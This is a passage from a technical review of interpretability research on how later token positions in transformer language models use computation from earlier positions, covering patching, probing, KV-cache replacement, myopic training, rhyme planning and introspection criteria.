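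Pairs with the same answer can't show whether the five positions carry the finished answer, because exchanging one 6 for another would change nothing. The lower half of the table comes from pairs with different answers and the same first number in the equation for $a$. In these pairs, patching would lead to the second problem's answer whether the positions carried the sub-answer, the answer or copies of the digits. The rates of about 8 per cent fall between the limits fixed beforehand, 10 per cent for concluding that the positions carry such information and 2 per cent for concluding that they don't. In a later analysis, most of the effect came from the "=" just before the answer, and patching any single layer mattered only from layer 20 on. The model may simply be starting to form the answer there.

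Patching could also miss a stored sub-answer that the model uses, because the original digits stay in place. A model that can read both the digits and the patched value may use the digits when the two disagree. Such backup routes can hide a contribution from patching, as they can from knockout. Even so, a model that normally depended on the stored value would probably give the predicted answer more than three times in a thousand.

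A probe read the sub-answer at the last prompt token with up to 58 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for always guessing the most common value. Yet replacing the whole vector at that token almost never produced the predicted answer.

The re-test, from a single-author preprint, covers one of the nine models and one type of problem, with small numbers, and the relay tests use only problems that the model answered correctly. Shalev Merin fixed the criteria for the main tests in advance and marks the analyses that came later, which makes the results more credible but no more general. The patching by Kudo and colleagues independently supports the view that the model computes sub-answers late when it writes a chain. The two-hop result agrees with what Biran and colleagues decoded at the first entity in other models. Neither earlier study replicates the relay test, so the claim about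 direct answers depends on the results from Qwen2.5-7B.

### Results already on the page

Once the model has written "B=5", a later step can read the 5 from the text. In Kudo and colleagues' experiment, patching "B=5" strongly affected the 5 in the later step "A=1+5", while patching the earlier "B=2+3" did not, so the model seems to reuse the written result rather than recalculate it. The patched vectors came from a run in which B had a different value, so the patch also changed which digit the model could read at that position. The result is therefore evidence that the model uses its chain, but it doesn't show whether the model also uses information beyond the tokens.

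The position just before a written result may encode information that the text doesn't show. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave a small Gemma model additions such as "327+471=" and probed the vector at the equals sign. The 800 problems included 400 that the model got wrong. Several kinds of probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer with about 92 per cent accuracy, and they did about as well at predicting the first digit of the correct answer.

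A probe that decodes the correct result might be adding the numbers itself. Sun and colleagues argue against this because probes could decode the two numbers at layer 5 but the correct result only in much deeper layers. This rules out a probe that can add any two numbers it can read. But the deeper vectors could contain a mixture of the inputs from which many functions are easy to learn, as in Qwen2.5-7B. Sun and colleagues are also cautious, and suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

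Probes trained on these simple additions could also detect errors in written solutions to word problems, with more than 80 per cent accuracy. When the researchers asked the model to redo the steps that the probes had flagged, it corrected up to 11 per cent of the wrong ones. So the states at the equals sign contain information about errors that at least an outside observer can use. Later positions have less access to it, because the probes on the simple additions did best in the last four or five of the model's 26 layers, and a later position can read information from those layers only in its own last few. Probing doesn't show whether later positions read it.

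Even a full chain of thought may affect the answer mainly through short phrases. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a finished chain of thought. ("Probe time" means the moment when the model answers, and does not refer to a probing classifier.) In one set of 1,500 trials, accuracy was 49.9 per cent without the chain and 84.2 per cent with it. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy only to 83.5 per cent. Shuffling blocks of three words lowered it to 78.3 per cent, and shuffling all the words lowered it to 69.6 per cent.

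Wang and Wei then inserted vectors from the version with three-word blocks into the run with fully shuffled words. In layers 4 to 12, this restored most of the difference in how strongly the model favoured the right option. The second and third positions in each block contributed more than the first, as expected if a word's vector also carries information about the words just before it. So a later position seems to use more than the isolated words, but for these questions it needs little of the argument's order.

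### Chains of thought without text

Some models replace the written chain of thought with a series of vectors. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI, a method that trains a model to produce several such vectors between the question and the answer. The model feeds each vector back in as its next input without choosing a token. The intermediate steps have no text, so any information the model uses from them to answer must come from its internal states.

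Their main example is a three-layer transformer with six of these latent positions. It receives three numbers and has to calculate

$$s_2 = x_1x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

where each result is a remainder after division by 50. The bridge value $s_2$ was decodable at all six latent positions, with a linear probe close to certain throughout. Probes couldn't find $x_3$ at any of them. The answer position apparently copies $x_3$ directly from the question and combines it with $s_2$ at the end.

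The answer depends on the latent positions as a group. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to any of the six or to the markers on either side, accuracy fell to 3.8 per cent, close to the 2 per cent expected from guessing among 50 values. The model couldn't compensate by recalculating $s_2$ from the question.

However, the positions were not equally important. The researchers gave the model a wrong value for $x_2$ and then restored the correct vector at one position. Restoring it at the marker that opens the latent chain could recover every answer. Restoring it at the first latent position recovered about 80 per cent, and restoring it in the earlier layers of the second recovered about 70 per cent. Restoring it at later positions recovered none, even though probes can read $s_2$ just as well there.

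In another knockout test, the answer position could attend to only one latent position or marker, and attending to any of the first four latent positions restored most of the accuracy. The third and fourth can therefore supply $s_2$, even though correcting either of them alone has no effect. This is likely because the patch corrects one copy of $s_2$ while the answer position still reads wrong copies elsewhere. Correcting the opening marker avoids this problem because the model then recomputes all the later positions from it. The fifth and sixth positions are the only ones where both the patching and knockout tests suggest that the value is readable but has no effect on the answer.

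Once calculations reached four steps, probes could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate results from the latent positions. Liang and Pan link this partly to the arithmetic, since multiplying by some numbers modulo 50 gives the same result for several inputs and so erases differences between earlier steps. With a prime modulus, where multiplying by anything other than zero preserves those differences, accuracy dropped and the intermediate results became hard or impossible to decode.

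## How deep into the earlier computation later positions read

In several of the patching experiments, replacing the vector at an earlier position stopped affecting the answer above a certain layer. In Shalev Merin's questions about capitals, for example, patching the city's vector in the lower layers of Qwen2.5-7B changed most answers, but patching it after layer 24 of 28 changed none. The cache also holds keys and values for the city from the last layers, but the answers apparently don't depend on them.

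Researchers can measure two depths. The first is the layer at which the reading position stops taking information from the source, which they can find by destroying the source's upper-layer vectors. The second is the layer at which further processing at the source stops mattering, which they can find by replacing those vectors with copies from a lower layer. The second depth can be lower than the first. For example, attention in layer 25 normally reads a vector that 24 layers have processed, but the vector from layer 15 might work just as well.

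### Noise, frozen vectors and swapped countries

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) ran both tests on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which each have 32 layers. In the noise test, they replaced the layer $k$ vectors at every position before the current one with random vectors of the same magnitude. In the freezing test, they copied the vectors from layer $k$ into all higher layers.

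On 194 questions of the form "What is the capital of Italy?", the models did about as well as usual if freezing began after about 15 layers, or if noise began after 20 to 25. When noise began at earlier layers, accuracy was close to chance. Between about layer 15 and layers 20 to 25, the last position still takes information from the earlier positions, but it doesn't need them to be processed any further. The subject-freezing tests in factual recall gave a similar result.

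They also replaced the vector at "Italy" with the vector at "France" from another prompt. In roughly the lower two thirds of the layers, this made the models answer "Paris", but in the top third the models still answered "Rome". The noise test is stronger evidence because it replaces all the earlier positions at once, leaving none that could still pass on the original information.

Results on other tasks were more mixed. Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, could add and subtract single digits with the top half of its layers frozen, but it tolerated noise only in the top 10 per cent. On questions about a paragraph, Llama2-7B tolerated freezing from layer 20, while Mistral-7B matched its normal score only when freezing began at layer 30. Noise substantially lowered the quality of both models' news summaries. Like blocked attention edges, random vectors can disrupt a model in ways unrelated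 to lost content, so a model's tolerance of noise is more informative than its failure.

### Replacing the prompt's cache during generation

*Probing the Prompt KV Cache* (Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) studies newer chat models that write out their solutions. The model reads the prompt and generates $W$ tokens. The researchers then replace the prompt's cached keys and values in layers $L$ and above, and the model continues with the altered cache. The layers below $L$ keep the prompt's original keys and values, and the generated tokens keep their own.

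One replacement is all zeros. The other, called filler, comes from a second prompt with the same chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's) but with the letter "a", repeated to the same length, instead of the user's text.

Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, normally solved 90 per cent of 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. When the replacement applied from layer 30 upward and was made before the model had generated any tokens, the model still solved 88 per cent with filler, but 48 per cent with zeros. With zeros from layer 27 upward, also before any tokens were generated, it solved 1 per cent. To reach 87 per cent, the model had to generate about 170 tokens before the replacement with zeros, but only about 25 tokens with filler. From layer 33 upward, the model matched its normal score with either replacement.

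Filler also did less harm than zeros in Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, and on two programming benchmarks.

### Why zeros do more damage than filler

Both replacements remove the details of the problem, so that loss can't explain the 40-point gap between them at layer 30. Filler preserves the prompt's template markers, its number of positions, and keys and values of the kind the model normally produces. Zeros remove all of these, along with the attention sink at the first position.

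In one problem, the model has to calculate the price of a $100 dog grooming after a 30 per cent discount. With zeros from layer 27 upward, Qwen3-4B repeated the word "dog" over and over. With filler, it wrote a coherent calculation but used a discount of 10 per cent, and answered $90 instead of $70. At layer 30, zeroing lowers accuracy by 42 percentage points and filler by only 2. Zeroing alone would therefore greatly overstate how much the model uses the problem's content in these layers.

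The wrong discount also suggests that the prompt's content in layers 27 and above still matters at the start of an answer. In another problem, filler changed the names Lily and Amy to Lia and Ava.

At lower layers, the content of the replacement matters much more. In one programming example, Qwen3-4B had to sort points by their distance from the origin. After 15 generated tokens, the researchers replaced the cache in layers 12 and above with one from a problem about gaps between prime numbers. The model kept the function name it had already written, then wrote a test for prime numbers. So the correct prompt's cache in the first 12 layers did not outweigh the wrong prompt's cache in the layers above. Across the programming problems, the model also needed more generated tokens to recover from caches of unrelated tasks than from filler.

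### Do later positions use the upper layers at all?

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that in the upper layers the prompt's form is enough without its content. The result at layer 30 supports this for short maths problems, but is easy to overinterpret.

The model may still be using the prompt's content even though accuracy recovers after 25 tokens. By then it may have restated the important numbers in its own text, or the cached keys and values of the generated tokens may contain them. The experiment never changes those keys and values, so it can't distinguish the two. A researcher could keep the same 25 tokens but recompute their keys and values from the altered prompt cache. If accuracy then fell, the original keys and values must have held useful information that the text did not express.

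GSM8K problems are also short, with a median prompt length of 147 tokens, and each answer depends on a few numbers. Small losses of detail would matter more in a summary. With 100 problems, the study can't rule out a loss of several points.

The models' size, 4 to 8 billion parameters, is less of a concern. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K examples. They skipped one layer at a time at all positions up to a chosen point and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model hardly changed the computation at those later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. However, skipping one layer at a time could miss a contribution spread over many layers.

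### Dropping the prompt from the upper layers

Attempts to process long prompts with less computation are a harsher test, because they remove keys and values from many layers at once. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) processed the prompt only in the lower layers of Llama-3.1-8B, while generated tokens still went through all 32 layers. In the upper layers, a generated token could attend to other generated tokens but not to the prompt. Some versions kept the prompt's first token in all layers.

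| Prompt's keys and values | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Finding an item in a long text | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 55.4 | 78.3 | 93.3 | 24.7 |
| Top 4 dropped, no further training | 55.3 | 77.5 | 93.2 | 20.8 |
| Top 8 dropped, no further training | 37.5 | 66.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| Top 8 dropped except first token, trained this way | 55.4 | 78.9 | 94.7 | 24.6 |
| Top 16 dropped except first token, trained this way | 29.1 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 22.4 |

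The first three score columns give the percentage of exact matches, and the last gives similarity to a reference summary. HotpotQA and TriviaQA are sets of questions about documents.

Without further training, the model could answer questions without the top eighth of the prompt's cache but not without the top quarter. This roughly agrees with the filler experiment, where the model still worked without content in the top sixth but made mistakes without it in the top quarter. The summaries got worse even when only four layers were missing. The versions without further training apparently dropped the first token as well, so part of the damage may come from losing the attention sink.

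Among models trained to work without the prompt in the top 8 layers, keeping the first token raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 49.1 to 51.2, close to the ordinary model's 51.4. Much of the "form" that filler preserves may therefore be a usable first position, though Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues did not test the parts of that form separately.

The model did not perform nearly as well without the top 16 layers, even after training. It therefore has to read the prompt beyond the middle of the stack, but the prompt itself may not need processing beyond that point.

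### Reading late from shallow states

*POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by skipping the last third of the layers only for prompt tokens before the last one. The model still computes keys and values for the skipped layers, using the vector that left the last active layer. This is the freezing test again, applied to those tokens. The last prompt token goes through every layer because it has to predict the first word of the answer.

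They chose these layers by multiplying each layer's update by a factor $g_\ell$, normally 1, with separate factors for the prompt and for generation. A layer's importance is

$$\tilde I_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g_\ell}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the generated tokens. A prompt factor can affect this loss only through the cache. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the last layers had scores near zero for the prompt and very high scores for generation.

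Skipping 10 of Llama's 32 layers only while processing the prompt, without retraining, lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 70.2 to 68.5 and its GSM8K score from 79.7 to 77.3. ShortGPT, a method that removes a quarter of the layers for both the prompt and the answer, lowered the GSM8K score to 0.4. It selects layers by a different rule, so the comparison isn't exact.

On HotpotQA, Llama lost about 2 points with 10 frozen layers, but lost 18 when Oh and colleagues dropped the prompt from 8 layers without retraining. The two studies used differently trained versions of the model and may have scored answers differently, but the gap is large. The upper layers read the prompt, and vectors from about two thirds of the way up supply most of what they need.

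### Models built to share a cache across layers

In some models, not every layer has its own key-value cache. In cross-layer attention, some layers compute their own queries but reuse the keys and values of an earlier layer (*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, 2026). *DepthGraft* (2026) distinguishes designs that share keys and values between neighbouring layers from designs that take them all from the lower part of the stack. In the second kind, the model can stop processing a prompt partway up the stack, because the lower layers have already produced all the keys and values that the upper layers will read.

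*Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) describes a decoder-decoder model, in which the upper blocks have no key or value projections and all read a single shared cache. What the upper blocks compute at a position can reach later positions only through the chosen token.

Xian (2026) measured the effect of this restriction in *Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History* by training 16-layer models with 126 million parameters. The eight upper layers shared a cache computed from the output of the eight lower ones. In one version, each upper layer could also read its own keys and values for the latest 128 positions. In the other, it could read them only for the current position. Access to the recent upper-layer states lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 1.4 per cent. Perplexity was lower with this access in all eight pairs of training runs,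 though the result on books from outside the training source was uncertain.

This is the most direct estimate of how much upper-layer states add once the lower half's output is available, and the amount is small. But the estimate comes from very small models that were trained with a shared cache from the start. Ordinary training doesn't push a model to put everything useful in its lower half, so an ordinary model may depend more on its upper half.

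Generated positions may also differ from prompt positions. In the top 8 layers, Oh and colleagues blocked generated tokens from attending to any prompt token except the first. When they also blocked generated tokens from attending to one another in those layers, the average score fell from 51.2 to 47.2. The upper layers therefore need access to recent generated positions, though the experiment doesn't show whether lower-layer states from those positions would have been enough.

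### The upper layers and the next token

In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half were about as important as earlier ones for the current position's prediction. When they projected each layer's vector onto the vocabulary, the result began to approach the final prediction at about the depth where layers stopped affecting later positions.

Later positions thus depend mainly on the lower half to two thirds of the layers at an earlier position, while the remaining layers mostly refine that position's prediction of its next token. The boundary varies with the model and the task, and later positions still read some information from above it. The next-token predictions at earlier positions in a prompt go unused, which is probably why the model can skip many of the upper layers there with little loss in performance.

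## Whether earlier positions compute for the benefit of later ones

When GPT-2 processes "Music" in "Beats Music is owned by", it computes facts about the company that it isn't about to write, and later positions use them. Training scores a model only on how well it predicts the next token at each position, so it isn't obvious why the model computes these facts. They may improve predictions later in the text, and training may have favoured computing them at "Music" for that reason. Or they may help predict the next token, in which case later positions benefit from work the model would have done anyway.

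Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call these explanations pre-caching and breadcrumbs. Under pre-caching, the model computes features that are irrelevant to predicting the next token but useful at later positions. Under breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token are also the most useful ones at later positions.

Under both explanations, later positions use results computed at earlier ones. The explanations differ only on why the earlier positions compute those results, so evidence for breadcrumbs does not show that later positions ignore earlier computation.

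In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues found that tokens beyond the next one can be decoded, to some extent, from a single hidden vector. This could happen whether the model computes information specifically for later positions or only computes what it needs to predict the next token. Suppose a probe on the vector at "the" in "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees" predicts "degrees", four tokens later. The model may have computed something at "the" to help predict that word later. But it may only have identified the text as a baking recipe, which it needs to do to predict "oven", and the probe may have learned that such recipes soon mention degrees. Patching wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, because replacing the vector could make both "oven" and "degrees" less likely in either case.

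### How training can reward preparation

Let $\ell_j$ be the loss for the prediction at position $j$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these losses, guided by the gradient, which records how the sum changes with each weight. A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position, but we can keep track of their effects by pretending that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$:

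$$\nabla_\theta \sum_j \ell_j = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ measure how the computation at a position affects the prediction made there. The terms with $j > i$ exist because attention carries results from $i$ to $j$. During training, these terms push the model to compute information at "the" that helps it predict "degrees" later.

Myopic training removes the terms with $j > i$. Later positions still attend to earlier ones, and the model can learn to make better use of the information there, but the losses at later positions no longer influence what the model computes at earlier ones. Wu and colleagues measure pre-caching by the myopia gap, the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. They prove that myopic training converges to a myopic model, but the proof assumes conditions, such as convexity, that real networks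 don't meet.

### A task that requires preparation

To check that transformers can learn pre-caching at all, Wu and colleagues designed a task that is very hard without it. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0 \\ \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1 \end{cases}$$

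The easy solution is to compute $\sin(10\,x_n)$ at every position in the first layer and use attention in the second to collect the last ten values. But the output at position $n$ never depends on $\sin(10\,x_n)$, so computing it there doesn't reduce the loss at that position. A model that doesn't compute the sines in advance must compute all ten from the raw numbers in one layer.

| | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
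|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error after ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Error after myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The errors are losses divided by $p$, and a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.26. Myopic training therefore did little or no better than that model, while ordinary training almost solved the task.

Linear probes recovered $\sin(10\,x_n)$ from position $n$ after the first layer of the ordinary models. The probes can't have calculated it from $x_n$, because the two have almost no linear relationship. Even the model trained with $p = 0.01$ computed the sine, although at that setting there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the next ten positions requires it.

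The same comparison on multiplication suggests that models can also use positions whose own output is trivial. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, written with the last digit first and padded with zeros to a fixed length. These zeros are easy to predict, so a model could use their positions for other calculations. Padding to ten digits instead of five improved the ordinary model, which then multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 99 per cent of the time. The myopic model's accuracy on such products fell from 39 to 5 per cent. Wu and colleagues think that training gave the myopic model no incentive to calculate at the zeros, and that the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

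### Small effects in ordinary text

Preparing for later positions might help less on natural text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so myopic training raised perplexity by about 13 per cent. A model that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33.

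Access to earlier positions thus lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, or 94 per cent as much. Breadcrumbs may account for less than 94 per cent of the benefit, because the myopic model also has access to the earlier words themselves, and much of the improvement may come from those.

A small gap shows that a model can do almost as well without pre-caching, but a particular model might still do a lot of it. Wu and colleagues therefore trained another network to make only the current prediction while reading earlier states from the trained ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later positions seems to raise the ordinary model's loss at the current position by only about 0.02.

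In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upward. These models had ordinary training before the myopic training, so they may have kept some features that the ordinary training had developed for use at later positions, which would make the measured gap too small. The texts were again only 64 tokens long, which limits how much preparation could help later positions. The trend matters more than the size of the gap because current models are far larger than any of these.

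### Features that do not help with the next token

Even without pre-caching, a model can compute a feature that doesn't help predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that the same weights operate at every position. If a feature helps predict the next token at some positions, the model learns to compute it there and may then compute it everywhere. They call this circuit sharing. Myopic training doesn't prevent it, so a low myopia gap doesn't mean that every feature helps predict the next token wherever it appears.

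To find out where a feature comes from, they first train a model and use a probe to find the feature's direction $w$ in the vector at a chosen layer and position. They then repeat the training with the same starting weights and data order. At each step, they measure how far the feature still is from its final value:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot r_{\theta} - w \cdot r_{\theta^*}\right)^2$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the vector in the partly trained model and $r_{\theta^*}$ is the vector in the finished one. The training signal has a direct part, from that position's own next-token loss, a pre-cached part, from losses at later positions that depend on the vector, and a shared part, from everything that bypasses the vector. The influence of each part is the amount by which it reduces $R$, summed over training.

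One study probed a network trained on Othello moves. Some discs on the board don't affect which moves are legal next, so a model could predict the next move without tracking them. The probes still recovered these discs better than chance, though less well than discs that do affect which moves are legal.

| Part of the training signal | Discs that affect the next move | Discs that don't |
|---|---|---|
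| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Later predictions made a small positive contribution to the model's tracking of discs that don't affect the next move, and sharing seems to have made a larger one. So the model seems to track much of the board because the same calculation is needed at other points in the game. These results come from a single trained model and the 16 central squares.

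Pre-caching was necessary in a toy task that resembles an induction head. The network had to find which tokens most often followed "A" in a random sequence. It can do this by marking every token that comes after an "A" in one layer and attending to the marked tokens in the next. The marks don't help predict the next token in a random sequence, and myopic networks failed to learn the task.

An address in a lookback is a mark of this kind, but in real text a model may not need pre-caching to produce it. For instance, knowing that the previous word was "Aunt" also helps to predict "Sally", so a model could learn to record the previous word from next-token prediction alone.

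Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer models on simple children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes decoded parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as without it. Only one of the features they tested, which tracks how far the story has progressed, seemed to depend on pre-caching.

The increase in loss is about six times the increase in GPT-2. This may be partly because the myopic training was stricter. As Rofin and colleagues describe it, this training also keeps later losses from adjusting how the model turns earlier vectors into keys and values. The models were also much smaller than GPT-2 and had far less training.

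### Later use in Gemma 2

Repeating the training of a large model costs too much, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues used a measure that needs only the finished model. They took features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15, removed one feature at a time at position $i$, and recorded the change $d_j$ in the model's prediction of each later token $j$. The measure compares the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one:

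$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.1 and the following ones by 0.3 in total, $Q$ is 0.3/0.1 = 3. The text is the same with and without the feature, so the changes in the following predictions must come through the cache. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were especially common among those with the highest and lowest $Q$.

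Rofin and colleagues use $Q$ to estimate how much of a feature's influence is pre-cached rather than direct, but the estimate holds only near the end of training. $Q$ directly measures later positions' use of a feature relative to its use for the next token. A feature that training produced entirely for the next token could therefore still have a high $Q$ if later positions came to use it.

Pal and colleagues had found that later tokens can be decoded, and Rofin and colleagues then tested whether high-$Q$ features make this possible. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and measured how closely each feature's direction matched the directions the maps used. This match correlated negatively with $Q$ at every distance, so the features with the most delayed effects contributed less to look-ahead than the direct ones. They see this as strong evidence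 that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs.

Decoding future words gives good evidence about look-ahead, but it is a poor way to search for pre-caching and doesn't show that pre-caching is rare. A model can prepare something useful without revealing which word will come three places later. For example, information linking "coffee" to Carla's cup matters only if someone later asks about the cup, and it does little to predict the words in between.

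### Grammars and paths

How far ahead a model's states contain information also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained models the size of a small GPT-3 on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through graphs. They compressed all the prompt's hidden states below the last layer into a single code $A$, and the last-layer state at a later generated position into another code $B$. They then calculated the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

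$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

With the grammar, there was only about a fifth as much information about a state ten tokens ahead as about the first. In the path-finding task, the prompt lists a graph's edges in random order, and the model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2, such as "1 11 8 2". For these four-node paths, by contrast, the prompt's states contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. With six-node paths, the amount of information also stayed comparatively high across the path.

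Part of this contrast may come from the tasks rather than the models. In path-finding, the edges in the prompt largely determine the path, while a sentence from the grammar can continue in many ways. States that only copied the prompt would therefore share more information with later states in path-finding than in the grammar task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning.

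In another of their tests, each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When the model wrote one correct path, the prompt's states contained more information about the correct path it didn't write than about the decoy: 7.6 times as much for short paths and 1.45 times as much for long ones. This difference is harder to explain by copying, because the prompt lists the edges of all three paths. The model had apparently done some of the pathfinding before it began to write, but the test doesn't show whether later positions used the results.

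They also trained models to predict several future tokens at each position, which directly rewards the models for encoding information about later tokens. This raised accuracy on long paths from 60 to 85 per cent but only modestly changed the planning horizon.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known example of apparent planning comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". They described the model's internal activity in terms of features and traced which ones contributed to each word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

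To test whether the model used these features, the researchers suppressed both and added one for "green". This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the end of the line to suit "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems and let the model rewrite the whole line, the line ended with that word in 70 per cent of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

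The suppression tests are strong evidence that later positions use a result computed at the line break and not contained in any word of the text. The 70 per cent figure is weaker evidence, because the altered line has different words throughout, and those words also help determine the ending.

It is harder to say whether the planned word is a case of pre-caching. It seems to help little in predicting the first word of the new line, which suggests that training produced it for later positions. But it influences words before the rhyme, and if it also helps to choose the first word of the line, training on the next-token loss at the line break would reinforce it directly. Interventions on a finished model show what a feature does but not which losses shaped it. One could test this by training a similar model myopically and checking whether planned words still appear at the line break.

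Most open models don't seem to use the line break in this way. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model tested from each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word clearly better than a probe one token later. The rhyme word was about eight tokens away on average, a distance at which probes on general text did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

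They then patched the line break with the vector from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, the second line rhymed with the new word in up to 63 per cent of attempts (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). The rate stayed close to zero in all the other models. Patching the position of "fright" did change the rhyme in most of them, so these models apparently take the rhyme directly from the position of the rhyme word, and may use only the word's sound. *What's the plan?* (2026) had also found that adding a vector to the model's states can change the rhyme, and Ma and Rui report that it located the effect at the last word of the line in most open models up to 30 billion parameters.

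In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word stopped working around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. This suggests the model normally reads the rhyme from the line break in its upper layers. Five attention heads do most of the copying. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads copied from the rhyme word, the rhyme changed in 57 per cent of attempts.

The experiment used only five pairs of prompts and measured rhymes rather than particular words. The line break in Gemma may therefore only pass on the sound that the next line has to end with, which the model had already computed at "fright". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features stood for whole words that the poem didn't yet contain.

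## Whether later positions can report on earlier internal states

Claude 3.5 Haiku could prepare the word "rabbit" at a line break and use it at the end of the next line. It doesn't follow that the model could say, if asked, that it had chosen the word in advance. One argument for such an ability is that later positions can access the internal vectors of earlier ones and use them to answer questions about the text, so a model can report on its own earlier processing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included a version of this argument in the document that made their model much more likely to detect an injected concept.

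The experiments on recall and binding support the two premises, but the conclusion needs more evidence. When Shalev Merin changed the country encoded at a city's name, the model used the altered vector to answer a geography question and gave the new country's capital. A report on its processing would have had to describe the intermediate step through a country or the change to the vector. A vector that encodes "France" need not encode how that information got there. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a similar point about sentiment analysis in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. A model uses its hidden states to classify a review as positive, but nobody considers this introspection.

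### Four criteria for a report

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its internal state:

- *Accuracy*: the description has to be true. A model that claims knowledge it lacks fails this condition.
- *Grounding*: the description has to depend causally on the state it describes. A model may correctly call itself a transformer only because it learned to say so in training.
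- *Internality*: the influence must not pass through the model's own written output. A model that reads its strange earlier replies and concludes that someone has tricked it into breaking its rules fails here.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model has to represent a fact about its state before it describes that state. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then add "love" only because of the stimulation.

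Interventions that change an earlier state but not the text can test grounding and internality directly. The fourth condition is harder to test, and Lindsey claims only indirect evidence for it, from asking the model questions such as whether it notices an unexpected thought. An impulse to say "love" doesn't answer that yes-or-no question, so the model seems to need a further step.

Singh and colleagues ask for tests in which real self-monitoring and a simple rule would give different answers, together with evidence from inside the model. A correct report of altered activations is not enough for them, because a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector's length exceeds a threshold would also be accurate and grounded.

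In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count a process as introspective if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider who can run the model could recompute every vector from the text.

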